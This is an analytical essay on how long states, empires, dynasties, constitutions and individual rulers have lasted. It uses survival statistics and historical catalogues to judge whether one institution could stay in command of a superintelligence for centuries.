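# How long ruling institutions last, and what that implies for commanding a superintelligence over centuries

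## What a base rate for a ruling institution measures

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work. Some proposals assume that such a system will be obedient and put one institution in command of it for centuries. That institution might be a national government, a council of governments or the board of a company. What does the record of past institutions imply about its chances of staying in command that long?

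A base rate is how often an event happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 30 out of 100 past councils dissolved within their first century, the base rate of dissolution in a first century is 30%. A forecaster who knows only that a new body is a council should start from that figure before considering what is special about it.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing that class. A commanding institution that governs a territory, runs on a written charter and answers to a board of trustees is a government, a constitutional order and a trust, and past examples of the three may have lasted for very different lengths of time. The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability, not only for frequentism, which defines probability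 as a frequency within some class. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal degree of belief. A forecaster can still work out the rate for several classes and state which resemblance to the commanding institution each one relies on.

No past institution has commanded a superintelligence, and some writers think AI could make institutions permanent. That is a reason to adjust the base rate, possibly by a lot, but we need to know the rate before we can tell how large an adjustment the argument has to justify.

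### The units that can end

"How long do ruling institutions last?" has no answer until someone specifies what has to last. There are at least six candidates:

- A ruler is one person in power.
- A dynasty is a succession of rulers from one family.
- A regime is the rules and the group that decide who governs a state.
- A constitution is the basic law that sets out the offices of government and their powers, usually in writing.
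- A state, in the definition that accompanies CSER's *Mortality of States Index (MOROS)*, a catalogue of state lifespans from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, is a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the population of a territory and extract resources from it by coercion.
- An organisation is any lasting body with members or staff, such as a church, a bank or a company, whether or not it governs anyone.

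France has had a state continuously since 1789, if one overlooks the German occupation of 1940 to 1944, but its regimes and constitutions have changed much more often. Scholars disagree on how many of each there have been. Coursier, in *Les régimes politiques en France de 1789 à aujourd’hui*, a handout for law students at Heidelberg, counts 13 regimes, five of them republics. Dunod's textbook *Constitutions et vie politique de 1789 à nos jours* lists 21 regimes and 16 written constitutions. Blachèr (2020), in *La Constitution de 1958, toujours d’actualité*, counts 15 constitutions since 1791, and Pierré-Caps (2018), in *Cours de Droit constitutionnel*, gives a range of 13 to 17 for the years up to 1958. Some of the disagreement is over whether to count texts that never took effect, such as the constitution of 1793, and the law of July 1940 that founded the Vichy regime.

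The choice of unit affects the averages too. Pierré-Caps puts the mean life of a constitution between 1789 and 1958 at 12 years. Without the constitutional laws of 1875, which lasted 65 years, the mean falls to 8 years and 4 months. He calls the second figure the mean life of a political regime, though the first was for constitutions. It's easy to make the same slip when comparing lifespans across sources.

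A regime's measured lifespan also depends on the start date chosen. An article in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire describes the Fifth Republic as the longest-lived French regime since the Revolution, because it dates the Third Republic from 1875 to 1940. Coursier dates the Third Republic from 1870, which gives it a lifespan of 70 years. The Fifth Republic, whose constitution took effect in October 1958, will not reach that age until 2028.

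In France, the units (rulers, regimes and the state) don't nest neatly inside one another. Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799 and held it until 1814 under three successive constitutions, first as consul, then as consul for life, then as emperor, so he outlasted two constitutions and a regime. By contrast, Blachèr counts 22 cabinets under the single constitution of the Fourth Republic in the 12 years from 1946 to 1958. The Banque de France, which dates from 1800, has outlasted every French regime except the current one.

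The relevant lifespan depends on what a plan for commanding a superintelligence relies on. If its founders trust a particular person, that person's tenure matters. If they trust a charter that limits what anyone may order, the lifespan of constitutions does. The lifespan of states is relevant only if the founders would accept any orderly government of the territory, whoever ran it and whatever its rules.

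The events of 1958 show how much this can matter. In Blachèr's account, the deputies made General de Gaulle head of government on 1 June, by 329 votes to 224, during a crisis over Algeria. A law of 3 June let his government prepare a new constitution, departing from the 1946 constitution's revision procedure. The drafting took three months, and voters approved the result on 28 September. An obedient superintelligence under orders to serve the lawful government of France would have carried out instructions before and after the change, without anyone having to steal or break into anything. The French state survived intact, but anyone who had relied on the limits in the 1946 constitution would have lost them within a few months.

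So the long life of some states is weak support for a plan that depends on a charter. Most plans will also need several things to survive together, perhaps the charter, the body that applies it and a state that protects them both. The chance that all of them survive cannot be higher than the chance that the most fragile one does.

### Termination and decay

A dataset's termination rule defines which event counts as the end of a state, regime, dynasty or constitution, and different rules give different lifespans for the same case. CSER keeps one version of its catalogue with the end dates that historians commonly accept, and a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. Under the stricter rule, the German occupation did not end the French state. CSER also warns that the catalogue does not yet distinguish the collapse of a society from a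 loss of independence, a change of ruling elite or a transformation of the government. Some of its entries are Egyptian and Chinese dynasties, so a "state" in the catalogue can be closer to what a historian of France would call a regime.

A list of start and end dates doesn't show decay, which happens when an institution loses its original purpose, constraints or real power while it still formally exists. France's Third Republic had three short constitutional laws, with 34 articles in total, instead of a single constitution. According to CJFA's *La République parlementaire française 1875 1958* (2019), a set of law-course notes, practice filled the gaps and produced a regime rather different from the one the drafters had wanted. In a table of lifespans, those laws count as a 65-year success, by far the longest of their era.

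The constitution of 1958 has changed more visibly. De Gaulle and his justice minister, Michel Debré, designed it to strengthen the executive and confine parliament. Blachèr counts 24 revisions between 1960 and 2018, including one in 1962 that let voters elect the president directly. The largest shift in the courts' role came without any amendment. The drafters had created the Constitutional Council to stop parliament from straying into the government's domain. In July 1971 the Council ruled that the constitution's preamble, which mentions the 1789 declaration of rights and the preamble to the 1946 constitution, bound the legislature, and it began to review ordinary laws against those texts. Blachèr concludes that the French still live under the constitution of 1958, but that by 2018 it no longer resembled the one its founder had conceived.

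It is debatable whether this counts as decay. Blachèr treats it as adaptation, and says the institutions were able to adjust to crises their founder could not have foreseen. In the 1971 ruling, a court reinterpreted one sentence and so added a limit on the French legislature's power, which most people would count as a gain. But someone who hands a superintelligence to an institution because of its stated purpose should care about such changes whether or not they are improvements.

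Termination dates can also understate how much of an institution survives. The French constitution of 1946 ended in 1958, yet legislators have had to respect its preamble, among other texts, since 1971. Counting the constitution as a complete loss would miss that part of what its drafters wanted has outlived it.

The first kind of mistake is more serious for a plan that needs one institution to survive and keep its original purpose. Over any given period, an institution can't be more likely to do both than to survive. Termination rates therefore set an upper limit on the plan's chance of success, and decay lowers that chance further by an amount that has to be measured separately.

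### Hazard, survival and half-life

Turning lifespans into probabilities requires survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Medical researchers use it to study patients' deaths, and engineers use it to study the failure of parts. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial on medical data, sets out its two central quantities. The survival function, S(t), is the probability of surviving beyond time t. For a group of institutions, it is the share that still exist at age t. The hazard rate is the chance that an institution ends at a given moment if it has survived until then. If 1,000 constitutions reach the age of 50 and five of them end within the next year, the hazard rate at 50 is 0.5% a year.

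The half-life is the time after which half of a group has ended.

Simple averages are unreliable when some lifespans are censored, meaning that the observer has only part of them, usually because the institution still exists when the data stop. Suppose three imaginary constitutions ended after 10, 15 and 20 years, and a fourth is still in force after 65. Leaving out the fourth gives a mean life of 15 years, but omits the longest-lived case. Counting it as ending today gives 27.5 years, which is still too low because it has not ended. If the hazard rate is the same at every age, the right estimate of that rate is the number of endings divided by the total years observed. Here that is 3 endings in 110 years, or about 2.7% a year, which implies a mean life of about 37 years.

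Such methods assume that censoring is uninformative, meaning that institutions that drop out of observation have the same prospects as those that remain. This is reasonable when observation of every institution ends on the same calendar date. It fails if, for example, a kingdom's records end because the kingdom was already collapsing.

The simplest model of a lifespan has a constant hazard, a rate h that does not depend on age. With exp for the exponential function, its formulas are:

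S(t) = exp(−ht)

mean lifespan = 1/h

half-life = 0.693/h

The first line assumes that a fraction h of the survivors ends every year. The share left after t years is then (1 − h)^t, which is very nearly exp(−ht) when h is small. Setting S(t) to one half and solving for t gives the third line, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, lists the same formulas for component failure and notes that the exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate.

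Suppose a class of institutions has a mean life of 220 years. The hazard rate is 1/220, about 0.45% a year, and the half-life is 0.693 × 220, about 152 years. The half-life is well below the mean because a few very old institutions pull the average up. Only about 37% of the institutions reach the age of 220, so any one of them will more likely than not fail before then.

A constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that an institution's age does not help predict how much longer it will last. If the model is right, an institution that has lasted 300 years has the same chance of surviving the next century as one founded today.

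Real institutions may not have a constant hazard. If the hazard rises with age, few institutions end in their early decades, many end close together later, and an old institution is more likely to end soon than a young one. If it falls with age, many end early and the survivors become steadily safer. Human mortality follows both patterns, falling after the first year of life and rising in old age.

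Two groups can have the same mean lifespan but differ widely in how many of their members last for centuries. NIST points out that one can approximate any failure curve by joining periods of constant hazard, so the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose an ageing group has a hazard of 0.1% a year for its first 150 years and 1% a year afterwards, while a second group's hazard falls from 2% a year to 0.2% after 50 years. Both have a mean lifespan within six years of 220. After 50 years, about 95% of the ageing group remains, compared with 37% of the second group. After 500 years, fewer than 3% of the ageing group remains, compared with about 15% of the second. A group with a constant hazard and a mean lifespan of 220 years would have about 80% left after 50 years and 10% after 500.

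A new institution commanding a superintelligence would start at age zero, even if its founders modeled it on much older ones. If an institution's yearly risk of ending falls with age, the low risk of a very old institution is a poor guide to the first decades of a new one, when the risk would be higher. If the risk rises with age, a first century without trouble would be weak evidence that the institution would survive its third.

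## Catalogues of states and empires

Several researchers have tried to find out which of these patterns past states followed. They took lists of states or empires with start and end dates and calculated how the risk of ending changed with age. Two of them, working separately, concluded that the risk didn't change. A larger team concluded that it rose for about two centuries and then levelled off.

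The oldest of the lists comes from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who mainly wanted to know how large empires grew. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he measured territory on the maps in historical atlases, usually with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area of a shape as its arm traces the outline. He drew curves of growth and decline for more than 100 states. Where it was unclear whether an empire had stayed in one piece, he gave the benefit of the doubt to the larger or more durable entity. In practice, he ignored times of trouble if the borders were much the same before and after.

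Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, uses those curves to measure duration as the time an empire spent above half of its stable maximum size. By that measure the median large polity lasted 130 years, and he found no change in the figure over 5,000 years. Only about 25 lasted more than two centuries. These durations are shorter than the time from founding to fall, because an empire can survive for a long time at less than half its peak size.

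### The case for a constant risk

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined 41 empires from Taagepera's catalogue, dating from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their durations fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, which implies that an empire had about a 0.45% chance of ending each year, regardless of its age. He compared the pattern with the lifespans of biological species and companies.

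Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the 41 durations, which have a mean of 215 years and a median of 130. They evidently follow Taagepera's definition, since the table gives Rome 400 years and the Byzantine Empire 350, although the latter existed in some form from 395 to 1453. So Arbesman's 220 years is an average time near full size, and the same empires must have existed for longer on average.

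A larger list gave a similar result. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) used 168 polities from a database that the economists Gokmen, Vermeulen and Vézina built to study trade within empires. He defines an empire as any polity with a ruling centre and at least one subordinate territory, and measures each from start to end. The mean duration was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. These figures are close to an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. With a mean of 298 years, its median, or half-life, would be 207.

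Ciliberti then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap at any age between the observed share of survivors and the share a model predicts. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that if lifespans were exponential, 71% of samples this size would show a gap at least as large. He calls this strong evidence for the exponential model, but adds in a footnote that a high p-value does not prove it. "Strong evidence" overstates the result, which gives no reason to reject a constant hazard but would also give no reason to reject several similar curves. Setting the model's mean equal to the mean of the data also made the test easier to pass, because it narrows the gap and raises the p-value.

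Ciliberti uses competition to explain why an old empire would be no safer than a young one. He borrows the Red Queen effect from the biologist Van Valen, who argued in 1973 that species have to keep adapting just to hold their place against rivals that are adapting too. Over 300 years, an empire learns to defend itself, but its neighbours also learn to attack.

Other things might warn of an empire's end even if its age does not, so Ciliberti also looked at territory. He counted how many modern countries each empire covered over time, then rescaled every lifespan to run from 0 to 1 so that he could average across empires. The average empire began at about two thirds of its maximum size and grew for the first 80% of its life. When it ended, it was still about as large as its lifetime average. Empires that lasted less than three centuries did not shrink before the end, while those that lasted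 longer shrank noticeably over roughly the last fifth of their lives.

He infers that large empires mostly fell to rare outside shocks, such as an invasion or a climate crisis, which goes further than the evidence. A count of modern countries is a coarse measure, because a dynasty could lose many Chinese provinces and still score one. The last fifth of a 100-year life is only 20 years, so approximate dates could hide a decline. He also relies on a model in which an empire expands along its borders, neighbours push back and outside shocks add noise. Without the shocks, the model produces an S-shaped growth curve that fits the average well until the last fifth. The misfit shows that something else happens near the end of long lives, but not that it comes from outside.

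### The case for ageing

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. They found that a state's risk of termination rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then stabilised.

Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) draws on 324 states from MOROS, the Cambridge catalogue, with dates between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. Repeating the analysis on 291 polities in Seshat, a databank on past societies that archaeologists maintain, gave similar results. A release from Washington State University compares the pattern with human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, whereas a state's risk stops rising, which lets a few states last much longer than usual. The team saw a similar pattern in premodern Europe, early American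 civilisations and Chinese dynasties.

Scheffer and his co-authors suggest that states lose resilience as they age, possibly because of environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions. Their evidence for this mechanism is weaker than their evidence for the pattern. It relies on "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from each disturbance. They cite two archaeological examples, early farmers in Europe and the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States. The Pueblo societies went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, about two centuries apart on average, and recovered more slowly each time. Two cases can show that the mechanism is possible, but not that it drove the risk in several hundred states.

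Every state could also have an internal clock that is hard to see in a list of lifespans. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of the Old World in which a growing population eventually produces more people seeking elite positions than there are positions, and the state collapses. The first states in large farming plains collapse after about 500 years. Their successors start with more people and last only about 200 years. Only 30% of the simulated states end this way, because growing neighbours annex the rest first. But the very largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals can invade them. The clock is built into the simulation, so the results are not evidence that real states had one. They do suggest that an institution with no strong rivals may face mainly internal risks.

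The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is also weaker support than it looks, because the two datasets share some entries. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) lists Seshat among his main sources, along with Taagepera's surveys, an encyclopedia of empires and a project on modern wars. Seshat also includes cultural periods that archaeologists distinguish by changes in material culture, but Kemp used only the entries that represented distinct states. CSER announced that Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* would draw on MOROS and the ageing paper, so any lifespans in the book would not be an independent test either.

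### Dynasties in China and Egypt

Dynasties offer a check on a different unit. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012), in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*, collected the durations of 31 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1911 and of 28 Egyptian dynasties between about 3000 BCE and 30 BCE. They fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the failure of materials and which lets the hazard rise or fall with age:

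S(t) = exp(−Ct^m)

h(t) = C × m × t^(m−1)

h(t) is the hazard at age t, C sets its overall level, and m is the shape. If m is 1, age drops out of the second formula, so the hazard is constant. The hazard rises with age if m is above 1 and falls if m is below 1.

For China, m was 0.999, which means the hazard was almost constant, at about 1% a year. For Egypt, m was 1.423. Putting the Egyptian values into the formula gives a hazard of about 0.3% a year at age 10, 0.9% at 100 and 1.4% at 300. Chen and colleagues added random errors of 10% to the durations 500 times, which barely changed either result.

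Small samples are a bigger problem here than dating errors. The standard formula gives a 95% margin of error on m of about ±0.27 for the Chinese list and ±0.41 for the Egyptian one. So the Chinese dynasties could have aged slightly, the Egyptian ones might hardly have aged at all, and the two countries might not differ.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless pooled the lists. They had tested whether the means and variances differed, found no significant difference, and concluded that both sets came from one population. But failing to detect a difference among 59 dynasties doesn't show that there is none. The pooled shape was 1.150, between a country with no sign of ageing and a country with a fairly strong sign of it. They went on to propose an ageing process for dynasties in general, in contrast to individual rulers. (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that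 the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate.)

Researchers disagree about whether a Chinese state's risk of ending falls, stays constant or rises with age. Kemp describes a study of 22 dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 that found a power law, meaning that the risk is inversely proportional to age, so a dynasty that has lasted 300 years has a third of the risk of one that has lasted 100. According to the Washington State University release, Chinese states had an upper limit of around 300 years, which suggests that the risk rises with age.

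The list of 31 dynasties is only weak evidence of an upper limit on how long a dynasty can last. The longest, the Qing, lasted 295 years. If all 31 had faced the same constant risk of ending, with their actual mean duration of 98 years, there would still be about a 23% chance that none reached 300. The absence of very old dynasties is harder to reconcile with the power law, which predicts a long tail of them.

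### Why the results differ

Sample size explains part of the dispute. In a simplified version of the ageing result, the hazard starts at zero, rises in a straight line for 200 years and then stays at 0.9% a year, which gives a mean lifespan of about 200 years. The share surviving to any given age differs by at most 20 percentage points from the share under a constant hazard with the same mean, and the gap is largest at an age of about 85. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 41 lifespans needs a gap of about 21 points to reject a model at the usual 5% level, so a test on a sample the size of Arbesman's could easily miss ageing this strong.

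Ciliberti's sample of 168 polities is large enough to detect steep ageing, because at that size the test needs a gap of only about 10 points. If the hazard only doubled over the first 200 years, the largest gap would be about 7 points, and a sample of 168 would often miss it. His result is therefore evidence against steep ageing among the polities on his list, but it doesn't rule out milder ageing.

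Another explanation is that the catalogues differ in how many short-lived states they contain. With a constant hazard and a mean of 215 years, eight or nine of Arbesman's 41 empires should have lasted less than 50 years. Only one did, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia, which lasted 30 years. A Weibull fit to these durations gives a shape of about 1.26, with a 95% range of roughly 0.96 to 1.56. So the data behind the best-known claim of a constant hazard suggest that empires' hazard rises with age, though not quite strongly enough to rule the claim out. Discover reports that Arbesman acknowledged that more complex equations describe the distribution more precisely. He preferred the exponential because it has only one parameter.

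The early failures may be missing because young empires really were safer, or because empires that failed young stayed too small, or left too few records, to get into an atlas. Selection of this kind is common in the field. *The imperial curve of large polities*, another study that draws on Taagepera's work, covers 46 societies chosen "intuitively" in a search for those whose size could be reconstructed at different stages.

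The Chinese list points towards the second reading. Chinese historians recorded even very brief dynasties, including the Later Han, which lasted three years. Of the 31 dynasties, 14 lasted less than 50 years, compared with about 12 expected under a constant hazard. So the list that looks most complete for short-lived dynasties shows no sign that young dynasties were less likely to fall. This isn't conclusive, because the list mixes short-lived regional regimes with dynasties that ruled the whole country, and such a mixture can hide a risk of collapse that rises with age within each group.

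MOROS also has a filter, because Kemp included only states that had institutional authority independent of their ruler's charisma and that continuously ruled a territory larger than one city. These criteria are sensible for defining a state, but the first would exclude a kingdom that fell apart when its founder died, so its early end would be missing from the data. Ciliberti's shortest-lived entries are the First Mexican Empire, Queen Zenobia's kingdom at Palmyra, the Third Reich and the Korean Empire, each of which lasted only a few years. Three of the four date from after 1800, outside the period Scheffer and colleagues studied.

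The omission of states that failed early probably can't explain all of the ageing result. If the catalogues omitted only states that ended within a generation or two, the measured risk would rise for perhaps 50 years and then flatten. Scheffer and colleagues found that it rose for about 200 years. For omissions to explain that, the catalogues would have to be missing many states that lasted a century or more, which is possible for the ancient world but less likely for medieval Europe or imperial China.

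The catalogues also provide less evidence than their number of entries suggests. Survival methods usually treat each ending as independent, but neighbouring states often fall together. Kemp gives 1177 BCE as the rough date for the collapse of a network of Bronze Age states, a process that took decades. Several endings in one crisis are weaker evidence of how risk changes with age than the same number spread over different centuries.

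### How coding changes the averages

MOROS takes its end dates from experts who, as Kemp notes, rarely define what they mean by an end. It can count Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new family on the Chinese throne, as a termination, as well as a full collapse. If founders want one particular body to command a superintelligence, either a coup or a collapse would end that body's command.

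CSER advises users to run every analysis on all versions of the catalogue, including the stricter version, which requires a long loss of sovereignty, and a subset of 59 "mega-empires" that covered more than a million square kilometres. Survival rates may differ between versions.

Kemp left out 30 polities because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain or contested. They include the Papal States, the Venetian Empire, the Teutonic Order and Elam, an ancient state in what is now Iran. Elam and Venice are among the five longest-lasting polities that Ciliberti includes. Without them, his mean would fall from 298 years to about 283.

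One doubtful case, such as Elam, can noticeably shift the average lifespan in a list of empires. Ciliberti gives Elam about 2,000 years, Arbesman lists it at 1,000, and MOROS has no entry for it. Dropping it from Arbesman's 41 empires lowers their mean from 215 years to 196, a larger change than most disputes over dates could cause. Counting Rome and Byzantium as one empire would raise the mean only to 221.

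Dividing an empire into dynasties has a larger effect. Ciliberti's database has an entry for every Chinese dynasty but treats Rome and Byzantium as long, unbroken polities. His wording leaves some doubt about whether he counts them as one polity, but he lists them as two of the five longest-lived, each at a little over 1,000 years. Dividing both into pieces of 98 years, the average length of a Chinese dynasty, would replace two entries with about 21 and lower the mean for the whole list from 298 years to about 268.

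Merging dynasties on the Chinese list would instead raise the mean lifespan. Chen and colleagues count the Western and Eastern Han as two dynasties, and split the Jin and the Song in the same way. Joining each pair raises the mean from 98 years to 108. Counting imperial China as one state with occasional interruptions would replace all 31 entries with a single lifespan of more than 2,100 years.

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as one state or empire, its end date can be uncertain. Crusaders seized and partitioned Constantinople in 1204, and the Ottomans conquered it in 1453. If the Byzantine Empire began in 395, it lasted 809 years by the first date and 1,058 by the second. Kemp records both the earliest and latest credible dates in such cases.

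### What the patterns imply at 300 years

The table compares the prospects of an institution that has already lasted 300 years with those of a new one under the different patterns, to check whether long survival is a good reason to prefer the older one. The last row uses the simplified ageing curve above, with a mean lifespan of about 200 years.

| Pattern | Chance that a new institution survives 100 years | Chance that a 300-year-old one survives 100 more |
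|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean 220 years (Arbesman) | 63% | 63% |
| Constant hazard, mean 298 years (Ciliberti) | 71% | 71% |
| Constant hazard, mean 98 years (Chinese dynasties, Chen and colleagues) | 36% | 36% |
| Steadily rising hazard (Egyptian dynasties, Chen and colleagues) | 54% | 22% |
| Hazard that rises for 200 years, then levels off (after Scheffer and colleagues) | 80% | 41% |

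No pattern in the table gives the old institution an advantage; only the power law would. If the hazard were exactly one divided by age, a 300-year-old institution would have a 75% chance of surviving another century, compared with 50% for a 100-year-old one. But the power law has the smallest sample of any finding, 22 dynasties from one country, and other analyses of Chinese dynasties contradict it.

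The ageing result is more encouraging for founders of a new institution, who could expect a fairly safe first century. But short-lived states missing from the catalogues are most likely to distort this early part of the curve, so a constant hazard is the more cautious assumption for those years.

The choice of unit affects the chance of survival more than the dispute over ageing does. Moving from Ciliberti's empires to Chinese dynasties lowers a new institution's chance of surviving a century from 71% to 36%. Replacing the simplified ageing curve with a constant hazard of the same mean lowers it from 80% to about 61%. The dynasties are the closer comparison in at least one respect, because a commanding institution is a particular group in charge rather than a territory with a continuous government.

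The states that lasted longest may not be good models for a plan that needs stability of purpose. According to a University of Exeter release on the ageing study, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it.

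## Records of rulers and successions

Every empire and dynasty in these catalogues depended on a series of rulers. Each time one died or lost the throne, rivals had a chance to fight over who would rule next. An institution meant to command a superintelligence for 300 years has the same weakness if a person heads it, because it will need many successive leaders. Historical records show how long rulers usually lasted, which determines the number of successions, and how often rulers were overthrown under different succession rules.

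### Length of reigns

Haywood and colleagues found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. That implies a mean reign of about 14 years and about a 7% chance of a reign ending in any given year. More surprisingly, the length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age when he took the throne. If old age had ended most reigns, emperors who took the throne at 60 would have ruled for much less time than those who took it at 20, and the yearly chance of a reign ending would have risen with time in office.

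Not everyone accepts that one rate held for two thousand years. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned web page, describes the economist Yasheng Huang's claim that Chinese emperors ruled longer as time went on, which he attributes to the imperial examination system. The page also shows how much such averages depend on which reigns are counted. For the Yuan dynasty, Huang gives a mean reign of 28 years and the political scientist Yuhua Wang gives 8.9, probably because Wang includes the very brief reigns and Huang divides the dynasty's 97 years among fewer emperors. A count of successions should include the brief reigns, because even an emperor who lasted a month had to be replaced.

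For Rome, Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood (2007), in *Brittle power*, found the same constant rate and concluded that emperors' reigns ended unexpectedly, without a build-up of political or economic trouble. Saleh reached a different answer in a 2019 study of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. He measured the time until an emperor died violently, as 43 of the 69 did, through murder, suicide or battle against a foreign enemy. His survival function adds together two Weibull curves:

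S(t) = 0.876 × exp(−(t/12.835)^0.618) + 0.124 × exp(−(t/14.833)^13.387)

The first curve has an exponent of 0.618, so its risk falls the longer a ruler is in power. The second has an exponent of 13.387, high enough to concentrate its deaths around the fifteenth year. Together they give a yearly risk of violent death of about 11% after one year in power, 4% after ten, 16% after fifteen and 4% again after twenty.

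Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, fitted a different formula to Saleh's data and found a similar shape. The risk of violent death fell for the first 13 years of a reign, jumped, and then fell again. They objected that Saleh's formula assumes that every emperor would eventually die violently, and estimated that about a quarter never would have. Saleh's assumption is still defensible, because an emperor who died naturally might have been killed if he had lived longer. Augustus, for example, died at 75, probably of natural causes, after what Ramos and colleagues count as 40 years in power.

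The two formulas agree closely on the share of emperors who had escaped a violent death, about 83% after one year and 49% after ten. But the yearly risk at the end of the first year is 11% in Saleh's formula and 27% in the one by Ramos and colleagues. With only 69 emperors, the share of survivors is much easier to estimate than the yearly risk. The later jump in risk is also based on only eight or nine emperors (12.4% of 69), including Nero.

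Khmaladze and his co-authors may still be right about reigns as a whole. They measured how long emperors ruled, however the reign ended, whereas Saleh studied violent deaths. An emperor's risk of natural death rises with age, which could offset the falling risk of violent death and keep the total risk roughly level. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would reconcile the results.

Ramos and colleagues then added 106 later emperors, most of whom ruled from Constantinople. Of these, 33 (31%) died violently, compared with 62% of the earlier group. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Byzantine usurpers often blinded a defeated emperor or sent him to a monastery instead of killing him. Among the earlier emperors, those who inherited the throne lasted longer before a violent death than those who seized it or received it from the senate. An emperor's birthplace made no detectable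 difference.

European monarchs of more recent centuries ruled for longer. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023) gives median reigns of 24 to 27 years in the four regions of Europe since 1354, compared with nine years for popes and six for the doges of Venice. The figures for monarchs are somewhat too high, because the sample leaves out the 22% who died before 40. Age explains much of the remaining gap, since electors who prefer experienced candidates choose older rulers and have to replace them more often. Half of the popes were 64 or older when they took office, and half of the doges were 70 or older, while the typical monarch was about 30.

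### Heirs, rivals and the rule of succession

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes two succession problems for a ruler who wants to stay in power. If he has no heir, the generals and nobles who support him can't expect anyone to reward their loyalty after his death, so they start preparing for a fight as he ages (the coordination problem). If he has an heir, that heir gains power the moment the ruler dies and may not want to wait (the crown-prince problem).

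European monarchies used three main rules of succession. Under election, the elite chose a king, usually from the royal family, so there was often no clear heir. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passed to the king's oldest brother, who was clearly next but might not live long enough to inherit. Under primogeniture, it passed to the oldest son. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture deals with both problems, because everyone knows who the heir is and the heir is young enough to be patient.

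Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war. The last column of the table divides the mean reign by the share deposed.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Mean reign | Years of rule per deposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
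| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 135 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 25 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 16 |

These differences could have other causes, because primogeniture spread over time and kings may have become safer over the same period for unrelated reasons. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes over time. After adjustment for the date alone, monarchs under primogeniture had a 75% lower hazard of deposition than elected ones. After further adjustment for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was 63% lower.

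Cause and effect could also run the other way, if only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. Twelve of the states changed their succession rule during the period, so the same country can be compared under different rules. In that comparison, the hazard of deposition was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, or 79% lower using an older reference book's definition of deposition. Under agnatic seniority, it was at least 2.6 times as high as under election. Having an heir of about the ruler's own age therefore seems to have been more dangerous than having no clear heir.

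This is good evidence by the standards of medieval history, but it isn't an experiment. Comparing a country with itself removes the influence of fixed features such as geography, but not that of a strong king who changed the succession law and frightened his nobles in the same decade. The coding of the laws also makes new rules look safer than they were. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a law as in force only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch then kept the throne for a year. If a king introduced primogeniture and his nobles ignored it when he died, they counted the resulting chaos under the old rule. The results were similar, though, when they also took account of long periods in which sons inherited by custom.

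In the study, monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs whose sons did. This ratio is less informative than it looks, because a deposition affects who comes next. A man who overthrows a king seldom hands the crown to the king's son.

*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* better isolates the effect of a succession by using monarchs' natural deaths in 28 states over 800 years. A coup usually happens when a country is already unstable, so a civil war that follows may have the same cause as the coup. A natural death can come at any time, so if civil wars are more common afterward, the succession itself is probably responsible. The study found that successions raised the risk of civil war substantially, and that wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.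 The random timing of deaths doesn't show that hereditary monarchy caused this decline, because no state adopted primogeniture at random.

Kokkonen and Sundell later wrote *The Politics of Succession* with Jørgen Møller. The book links primogeniture in 27 monarchies to fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups, longer reigns and longer-lived dynasties, according to *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet. One of the three adds in *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022) that opponents sometimes deposed a sitting monarch because they expected a disputed succession.

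In a study of the same number of monarchies, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that monarchs with more relatives were less likely to lose the throne. Male relatives mainly protected against challengers from outside the family, while female relatives also reduced the risk from challengers within it.

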